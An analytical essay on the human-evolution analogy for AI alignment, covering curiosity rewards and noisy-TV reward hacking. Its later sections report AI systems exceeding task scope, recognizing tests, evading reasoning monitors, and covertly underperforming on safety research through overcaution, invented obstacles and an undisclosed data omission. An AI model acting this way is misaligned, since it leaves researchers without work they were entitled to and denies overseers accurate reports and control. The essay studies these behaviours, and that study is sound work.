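Without a breeder, the trait that selection favours can keep changing. Birds in England ate the moths they could see most easily, which favoured pale moths until factories blackened the surroundings, then dark moths, and then pale ones again once the air was cleaner. The favoured moths were the fitter ones in all three periods, even though their colour changed.

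Sotala applies this to human desires. Selection favoured people who wanted sex, cared for babies, enjoyed making things and sought respect, and people still do all of this. He also doubts that contraception broke a simple link between sex and children. The desire for sex was never enough, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it, and some foragers limited their families through infanticide or neglect. He cites a 2022 poll in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them, so 78% had children or wanted them. One critic replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. This is a good reason to think contraception made a large difference, even if family planning is ancient.

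dynomight tried to score how well such drives have survived. The list came from psychological research on human motives, and a score of 10 means that people today pursue the goal as strongly as their ancestors did.

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Avoiding violence and accidents | 9 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
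| Parenting | 7 |
| Having friends and family | 6 |

The average is 8.2. dynomight made the numbers up, and says so, but most people's guesses would probably also come out fairly high. (Curiosity isn't on the list. It would presumably score well, given how much people still explore and learn.)

The score for status follows a suggestion by Eli Tyre, whose essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that people reliably learn what counts as high status and then pursue it, even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Tyre later conceded that the essay was badly written and said he didn't think evolution had succeeded in aligning humans. He meant that selection can sometimes give people a fairly abstract goal, which makes it harder to argue that people lack a desire for fitness because fitness is too abstract. Byrnes doubts that status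 itself is the goal. He suspects that people have a simpler desire to be liked and admired, and learn what satisfies it.

The drive for status also shows the main weakness in Sotala's defence. Kaplan and colleagues identified it as one of the drives that lead parents to have fewer children. A drive can therefore survive intact and still stop producing the result that selection once favoured it for, just as the CoinRun agent was still behaving consistently when it ran past the coin.

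Sotala accepts that old drives can have new consequences, but he rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has departed catastrophically from what selection favoured. He imagines a tribal warrior who visits a modern city and despises office work, but still understands why people there want love, respect and power. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect that trained drives will remain recognizable in new conditions, but it doesn't show whether they will still have good results.

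dynomight ended up with two conclusions that pull against each other. One could imagine a world in which people invented birth control and then had no more babies, and ours is very different from that. Parents plan their children carefully, and some go through difficult treatments to have them. But hardly anyone donates eggs or sperm on a large scale, even though nothing else would spread their genes so well. dynomight also gives much of the credit for today's births to cultures that teach people to value children, and not to inherited drives alone.

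### TekhneMakre's change of mind

TekhneMakre was one of the few people in these discussions who said they had changed their minds, though not in the direction Cannell wanted. At the start of the dialogue, TekhneMakre was willing to say that humans are misaligned with evolution. By the end, TekhneMakre doubted that this made sense, because evolution has no utility function, meaning it doesn't act on a ranking of possible futures from better to worse.

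Evolution resembles a program that searches for computer chip layouts with short delays. The program is very good at finding them, but nothing in it specifies what the world should look like in a century, whereas people who build AI do care about the distant future. Cannell disagreed, arguing that an optimizing process's utility function is the direction in which it changes the world, and that for evolution this direction is fitness.

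TekhneMakre proposed two terms to replace the old one. An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it for one thing and it pursues another. It is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it acts against what its maker wants. Humans are selection-misaligned with evolution, but they can't be values-misaligned with it, because evolution doesn't want anything.

This brought TekhneMakre close to Soares, who had already granted in 2022 that evolution cannot want anything. If it can't, we cannot settle whether humans are a success by discovering evolution's true goal, and the measure of success we choose has to depend on what we want to know.

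### Which yardstick supports which verdict?

The number of copies supports Cannell. Humans far outnumber every other ape because they used their intelligence. Counting copies is the right way to judge whether a new kind of mind destroyed what the process that created it had been producing, and so far the human mind hasn't.

The shortfall supports Soares and TekhneMakre. Most people with the means to raise more children don't, and this would be true even if births were somewhat higher. The shortfall is the right measure for Soares's stronger claim that a future shaped by a mind with slightly different goals would contain only a little of what we value.

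Share of the gene pool doesn't measure whether a species as a whole has succeeded. It explains why selection can't be relied on to keep a species numerous, and it shows how little most people care about outbreeding their neighbours.

An exchange under Cannell's essay shows how this choice affects the verdict. A critic guessed that the future would achieve about 1% of what was possible by evolution's standard, and called that a failure. Cannell didn't think the percentage mattered much. He said the most wealth anyone could have might be $100 trillion, but nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich. By then the two almost agreed about the facts. Someone afraid of extinction would be relieved by 1%, even though it would be a disaster to someone who hopes for most of what the future could hold.

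### Does success so far predict success later?

Cannell accepts only the past as evidence. When critics said that people would one day give up DNA or that AI would wipe them out, he called the argument circular, since it uses a prediction of failure to prove that failure is likely. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* replied that Cannell's own argument was circular. If AI is about to kill everyone, the commenter argued, humans are not doing well at surviving, so calling them a success assumes that the danger isn't real.

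Cannell can escape this by limiting his claim to the past, but the claim is then less useful for predicting what comes next. TekhneMakre also pointed out that people's present intentions are already evidence of what they will do. If the owners of a profitable company all say they hope to close it, its past profits are a poor guide to its future. TekhneMakre and several other commenters hope that humanity will move beyond biology, but they are hardly typical. Cannell also doubted that such opinions predict much, since the opinions of people in 1900 would have been a poor guide to 2023.

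A better reason for doubt is that improved technology no longer leads almost automatically to more surviving children, as it did during most of the growth in human numbers. When Cannell wrote, one of his defenders could still say that world fertility was above replacement, but that is probably no longer true.

Low fertility alone would take a long time to make humans a failure by his standard. If women worldwide had 1.65 children each, against a replacement level of 2.2, each generation would be three-quarters the size of the one before. The population would take 24 generations, or about 720 years, to fall from 8.3 billion to 8.3 million. Selection for larger families would have many generations to act, so I think Cannell is right that humans are unlikely to die out just because they prefer other things to children. A change that people make deliberately, or the loss of control over an AI,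 could happen much faster.

Even if selection had enough time, we might not learn much about motives from the result. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a hypothetical in which technology stays at its current level while human evolution continues for vastly longer. The people who came to dominate might value the spread of their genes for its own sake, simply want as many children as possible, or have quite different long-term plans and breed only to gain power for them. All three groups would look equally successful by a count of gene copies, but the last might stop having children once it had enough power.

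Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many people with different wishes. Humanity's fate has never rested on one person's wishes, and couples who want no children live alongside couples who want five. A reader of the dialogue asked him to suppose that there was only one superintelligent AI, and that it cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximizing their descendants. Cannell agreed that this would not count as a success on average. He compared it to a medieval person suddenly taking over the world by magic, and estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness.

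He instead expects many AIs, each at least slightly attached to humanity, whose selfish aims conflict and so largely cancel out. But AIs trained in similar ways could share the same faults, which would not cancel out, much as people in nearly every country have come to have fewer children.

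## Whether the human case carries over to AI training

We can learn about AI from the human case only to the extent that AI training resembles the process that produced people. Researchers have compared the two in different ways, and curiosity has a different role in each comparison.

Soares compares training to evolution and the trained network to a person. The alternative is to compare training to one person's lifetime of learning. In that comparison, genes correspond to the code developers write before training starts, and innate drives correspond to the rewards in that code.

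| In humans | If evolution is like training | If a lifetime is like training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training algorithm | Developers trying out designs |
| Innate drives | Goals the AI has after training | Rewards the AI gets during training |
| Learning during life | Learning after training | Training |
| An adult's tastes and plans | What the AI does with its goals | Goals the AI has after training |

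A person might spend every evening exploring the world of a video game. On the first comparison, selection trained this person to want novelty, but the desire no longer has the effect that selection favoured it for. On the second, novelty is the reward, and the person has successfully learned where to get it, but the reward no longer leads to children.

Developers would fix these two faults differently. An AI that learned the wrong goal from a good reward, as the CoinRun agent did, needs more varied training, but if the reward was bad and the AI learned exactly what it was rewarded for, developers need to improve the reward.

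Quintin Pope, the AI researcher who objected to Soares's analogy, argued for the lifetime comparison in 2023. He pointed out that people today, unlike foragers moved to a city, have been learning since birth in the conditions they live in. In CoinRun, the researchers trained an agent and then moved the coin. To imitate modern life, they would have had to train a new agent from scratch in the new levels, with the same reward. Pope concluded that the contrast between ancestral and modern behaviour provides almost no evidence about how a trained AI will act when its surroundings change. He thought a human lifetime was a better guide, though still not a very good one.

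Modern people learned their habits in modern conditions, but they inherited their drives from people who lived in very different ones. The human case is therefore still evidence about whether a reward that suits one set of conditions gives good results in another. Developers face that question whenever they reuse a reward to train a more capable model.

### A leap that happened once

Pope also disputed Soares's reason for expecting AI's abilities to leap ahead of its alignment. He thought human abilities had leapt because evolution was wasteful in an unusual way that AI training is not.

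If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, and evolution then makes one small change to the genes. Humans pass some of their learning on by teaching their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, as Pope supposed, culture would still contribute over 100,000 adjustments for each one that evolution makes.

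Human brains therefore didn't have to improve suddenly for human abilities to grow rapidly. They had been learning quickly all along, and culture allowed what they learned to accumulate. AI developers have no similar untapped source of progress. They already spend most of their computing power on training a few large models, and those models learn from human writing, so they start with the benefit of culture. To repeat the failure seen in human evolution, Pope argued, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards left out what people want, give it billions of times more learning than the process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised.

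He still thought AI could advance very fast, either by helping with AI research or by gathering its own training data. He considered the second route riskier, since a model that keeps choosing what to learn from might drift from human values. But he expected developers to be able to test and adjust along the way. He compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent technical advances and didn't expect any of the 88 pairs to clash catastrophically.

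Pope's account is better at explaining why humans pulled ahead of other animals than why later progress came when it did. People were passing on knowledge for tens of thousands of years before farming, and progress sped up again in the eighteenth century, long after the bottleneck he describes had gone. Kremer's model and Mokyr's history suggest that progress can also accelerate when more minds share ideas or when people learn why things work, and both could happen with AI.

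### Ev and her humans

Byrnes replied in January 2025 that the effects of accumulating knowledge matter most. He describes a loop in which people generate, judge and accumulate ideas, which keeps putting them in situations that none of their ancestors faced. An AI that could do this by itself would also create new conditions, even if its training had wasted nothing.

He illustrates this with a story about Ev, a designer who makes humans and is then surprised by what they do. Ev resembles an AI company more closely than natural selection does, because she can look ahead and have intentions. But she can't foresee everything. If she made people curious so that they would explore the savannah, she could watch them in every valley she knew of without finding out how they would react to video games, which they hadn't invented yet.

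Pope and Byrnes could both be right, because Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap like the human one Pope explains. An AI that moved gradually into unfamiliar conditions could still reach a point where its goals no longer led to what its developers wanted.

Byrnes wrote that the AI models then available to the public could not generate, judge and accumulate ideas in this way. The best systems can now do so in mathematics. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm without human input. The algorithm solves a standard logic problem in less than exponential time, which many researchers had believed impossible.

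Yudkowsky's claim that reality corrects false beliefs holds best in mathematics, because a proof checker rejects a mistake at once. But proving a theorem does little to change an AI's surroundings, so Byrnes's argument applies more directly to AI that invents tools or improves other AI. Using AI to improve other AI was Pope's first route to rapid progress, and it is becoming feasible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

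### Can a machine explore without being curious?

An AI has to investigate things to make discoveries, but Soares argues that it needn't enjoy doing so. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that human curiosity doesn't even lead people to useful explanations especially well. For a long time, people were satisfied with the idea that a god threw lightning bolts, and many students find the real explanation boring, although it is far more useful.

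The supplement describes a hypothetical superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe. It would explore more thoroughly than any human, but once further improvements became tiny, it would stop exploring and make the best recipe forever.

The supplement concedes that training might make some drives like curiosity part of an AI's goals, though probably not the human version. It suggests that the AI might later replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. That seems likely if curiosity is only a habit that helps the AI get other things. But the supplement also argues that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would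 refuse to stop valuing it.

Other researchers expect developers to build curiosity into AI deliberately, because a learner in a complicated world may need curiosity before it can plan well. They consider this dangerous, since an AI with such a drive might want to rescue someone from a burning house but also want to see how people behave when they are on fire. It would be better if the AI looked for information only because it wanted the person to live, as people can read a dull manual only because they need to fix something. Developers could switch the drive off once the AI can plan well enough without it, which fits the simulations by Sorg and colleagues.

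Machines may also need less curiosity than animals because they can share what they learn. A kitten has to play to learn to pounce because an adult cat can't copy its skills into the kitten's brain, but a new robot can start with everything earlier robots learned. A fleet of robots could even explore without any curious members, if each kept testing a different guess and they pooled the results.

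Some people hope that a curious AI would keep humans around because we are interesting. Soares doubts it, since looking after people is unlikely to be the most efficient way to satisfy a machine's curiosity.

### A reward for surprise

Researchers have tried to build curiosity into machines since at least the early 1990s. A common approach is to reward an agent when something happens that it failed to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the formula

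reward = (η / 2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are numbers that describe what the agent sees, the double bars measure the distance between the predicted and actual features, and η scales the reward. If η is 0.1 and the agent predicts that a feature will be 3 when it turns out to be 7, the reward is 0.05 × 4² = 0.8. If the agent predicts 6 next time, the reward falls to 0.05. Once the prediction is right, the reward is zero, and the agent has to go somewhere else to find more.

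Some things never become predictable. Suppose a television shows 0 or 10 at random. The best prediction is 5, which is always wrong by 5, so the agent earns 0.05 × 5² = 1.25 every time the picture changes. It could keep earning this reward forever without learning anything.

As a partial remedy, Pathak and colleagues trained one network to infer the agent's action from what the agent saw before and after it. Tracking things the agent couldn't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind, didn't help with this task. A second network made its predictions using only the features the first had learned, so the agent got little or no reward for watching the leaves.

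Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments using only rewards of this type. Agents using Pathak's method outscored agents that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games. The curious agents usually avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When two of them played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

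The curious agents did well partly because of how people design games. A good game keeps showing new things to players who make progress, so novelty and points tend to go together, which made curiosity a useful proxy for points. In games where novelty and points didn't go together, some curious agents scored worse than random ones.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in a maze of nine rooms and let the agent change the channel. Without the television, curious agents usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents rewarded only for reaching it never found it. The television made the curious agents learn far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently. Pathak's remedy couldn't filter out the television because the agent's own actions now changed the picture.

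*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the television as reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects the reward without doing what the reward was for. The pictures have no value as information, but they keep the prediction error high. On the lifetime comparison, the agent resembles a person who stays indoors exploring video games, because both have found a source of reward that their designer didn't intend.

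*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates uncertainty that more experience can reduce from noise that it can't, and proposes rewarding learning progress instead of surprise. If an agent's prediction error in a new room falls from 16 to 9, the agent gets a reward. Its error on the noisy television stays at 25, so it gets no reward for watching. Researchers had suggested rewarding learning progress long before, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure it.

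### Exploration rewards for language models

Developers now use related rewards to train language models such as Claude and GPT. They give a model problems with checkable answers and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. The model often settles on a few ways of answering and stops trying others. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its choices over possible next words.

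One remedy is to add a bonus for being unsure. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) measure curiosity by how low a probability the model assigned to its answer and by how much several predictions of the answer's value disagree. According to their analysis, the first bonus penalizes confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many alternatives, including bonuses for answers that differ in meaning from the others.

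The simplest bonus rewards entropy directly. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) finds this bonus fragile when a model reasons at length, because it can push the model towards choosing words almost at random. Suppose the bonus gives each word a 0.1% chance of being nonsense. About 90% of 100-word answers would contain no nonsense, compared with less than 1% of 5,000-word answers.

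*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers, to avoid rewarding nonsense. It measures how surprising each answer is against an unchanged earlier version of the model, so the standard of novelty stays fixed. In small trials, an entropy bonus did about as well but was less stable, and some other variants did worse than no bonus. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a reward for departing from the model's previous behaviour prevented entropy collapse on two sets of maths problems and improved accuracy.

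Exploration bonuses don't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by looking up documents. One version earned a point for each correct answer, and another could also earn an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. On one group of problems, the version with the bonus solved four that the original model couldn't, but failed three that the original could. The version without the bonus made a larger net gain. The agent already searched in many different ways before training, so the bonus may have had little to add.

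It is also uncertain how much these models discover during training. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) cites evidence that training can make a model's most common answer more accurate without increasing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. A model might go from solving a problem once in ten tries to nine times in ten, yet still fail every problem it had never solved before.

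That paper's own method is to train a separate network to explore and pass only selected attempts to the main model. A company could therefore give one network a reward for novelty and release another that never received it. This separation wasn't possible in human evolution, because the people who explored also had to have children.

Even a model that receives a novelty bonus needn't come to want novelty. The bonus shapes its behaviour during training and then stops. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses curiosity only as a trigger for looking things up. When a phone-operating agent is unsure how to use an unfamiliar app, it looks up information and saves it for later. So far, exploration rewards look like optional tools, and there is little reason to think every capable AI will have a drive like human curiosity.

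### Faster correction and fewer independent minds

Developers can correct an AI's behaviour much faster than selection can correct people's. By the earlier estimate, selection for larger families might take 240 years to bring fertility back to replacement, whereas the CoinRun researchers only had to retrain their agent.

Commercial models offer similar examples. In 2026 OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while its successor did so in none of the tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Developers can also withhold a model, as OpenAI did in September with a later version, Astra 6.1, because it didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks or report accurately on what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra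 model over safety worries*.

Fast correction works only for problems that developers notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. Longer tasks produced new failures, which fits Soares's argument, but the company could stop and respond, as Pope expected.

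Tests can also become less reliable as models improve. Zvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass and still misbehave later. Natural selection doesn't have this weakness, because it acts on how many offspring organisms leave.

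Cannell's optimism relied on humanity being a varied population, but one AI system might act in many places at once. Suppose each newly formed mind has a 1% chance of some dangerous fault. Among 1,000 minds that formed independently, about ten would have it, and the rest could resist them. If all 1,000 are copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of faulty minds is the same, but if the copies were faulty, there would be no sound minds left to resist them.

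### A model that held back

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) provides the best recent evidence of an AI's behaviour drifting during training. In August, staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research had noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days until a researcher switched to another model.

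OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

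The Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives the size of the gap after OpenAI removed various groups of attempts:

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those with an explicit decision to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also those with any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Astra's written reasoning rarely showed a decision to do less, but it often contained doubt about whether the task was right. This doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, because the attempts with doubts may have differed from the others in other ways.

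The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage in which rewards shape a model's behaviour, and grew to six points as that stage went on. This looks like the pattern Soares feared, in which further training makes a model more capable but no more willing to do what its developers want.

The details fit his argument less well. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives missing from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's simplest explanation was excessive caution. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety group Apollo Research, who suspects safety research resembles the tasks models learn to refuse. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%. If this explanation is right, Astra underperformed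 because it applied a safety lesson too broadly.

Excessive caution doesn't excuse the concealment. In one case, Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of data it had been asked to export and decided not to mention the omission. The AI researcher Neel Nanda commented that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

It is also unclear whether Astra learned the wrong goal from good rewards or learned what bad rewards taught it. IT之家 reports that in certain tests, one of the automated graders used in training scored quietly doing less higher than openly refusing or doing the whole job. If that grader caused the problem, which OpenAI couldn't establish, Astra resembles the agent in front of the television more than the one that ran past the coin. Reversing the changes that one set of training data had made to the model closed the gap, but further experiments didn't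 show that this data alone was responsible.

The visible form of the effect was also uncommon in ordinary use. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, since poor work also appeared in controlled tests where the reasoning contained no such decision.

### Four cases

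Humans may have failed or succeeded by the standard of fitness, and AI training may or may not resemble the process that produced them, so the two disputes together allow four possibilities.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much one case should count. For someone who starts with no idea how often powerful learners fail by the standard that shaped them, the estimated chance that the next one will fail is

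(failures seen + 1) / (cases seen + 2)

With no cases, the estimate is 1/2. The table shows how the estimate changes if the human case counts fully, and if it is so unlike AI training that it counts as only a tenth of a case.

| | Counts fully | Counts as a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Humans failed | 67% | 52% |
| Humans succeeded | 33% | 48% |

These show that the verdict on humans matters a good deal if AI training closely resembles human evolution, and very little otherwise. They aren't forecasts about AI, since hardly anyone starts from complete ignorance.

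If humans failed to serve genetic fitness and AI training closely resembles human evolution, Soares has a real example of what he fears. But humans failed only partly, since they have far fewer children than they could but still outnumber every other ape. By itself, the example suggests that an AI would give its developers some of what they wanted, but much less than it could. To conclude that AI would kill everyone, Soares needs further arguments, such as his claim that an AI with almost any goal would resist being shut down.

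If humans succeeded and AI training closely resembles human evolution, Cannell is right to take some comfort. Humans' rough drives kept increasing the population as farming, cities and industry developed. But for most of that time, better technology led almost automatically to more surviving children. AI developers would need something similar to keep their systems' goals tied to human welfare as those systems became more capable.

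If humans failed to serve genetic fitness but AI training is too different from evolution for the comparison to hold, Soares loses his example but not his whole argument. Contact with the world would still correct an AI's false beliefs more readily than its unwanted goals. Judging whether developers could make up for that difference would require evidence from AI itself, such as CoinRun and the tests of Astra.

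Even if humans succeeded in evolutionary terms, Cannell can't use the 8.3 billion people alive today as reassurance about AI if AI training is too different from evolution. The same difference would also rule out using evolution as a warning.

The lifetime comparison suggests a narrower lesson from the human case, that rewards can stop producing the intended results when a learner finds new ways to earn them. The noisy television experiment also demonstrates this. Researchers can repeat such experiments with one thing changed, which they can't do with human history. As AI experiments accumulate, the human case also carries less weight. If 20 experiments, each as informative as the human case, produced ten failures, Laplace's rule would give a 50% chance that the next would fail. Counting the human case as one more failure would raise that only to 52%.
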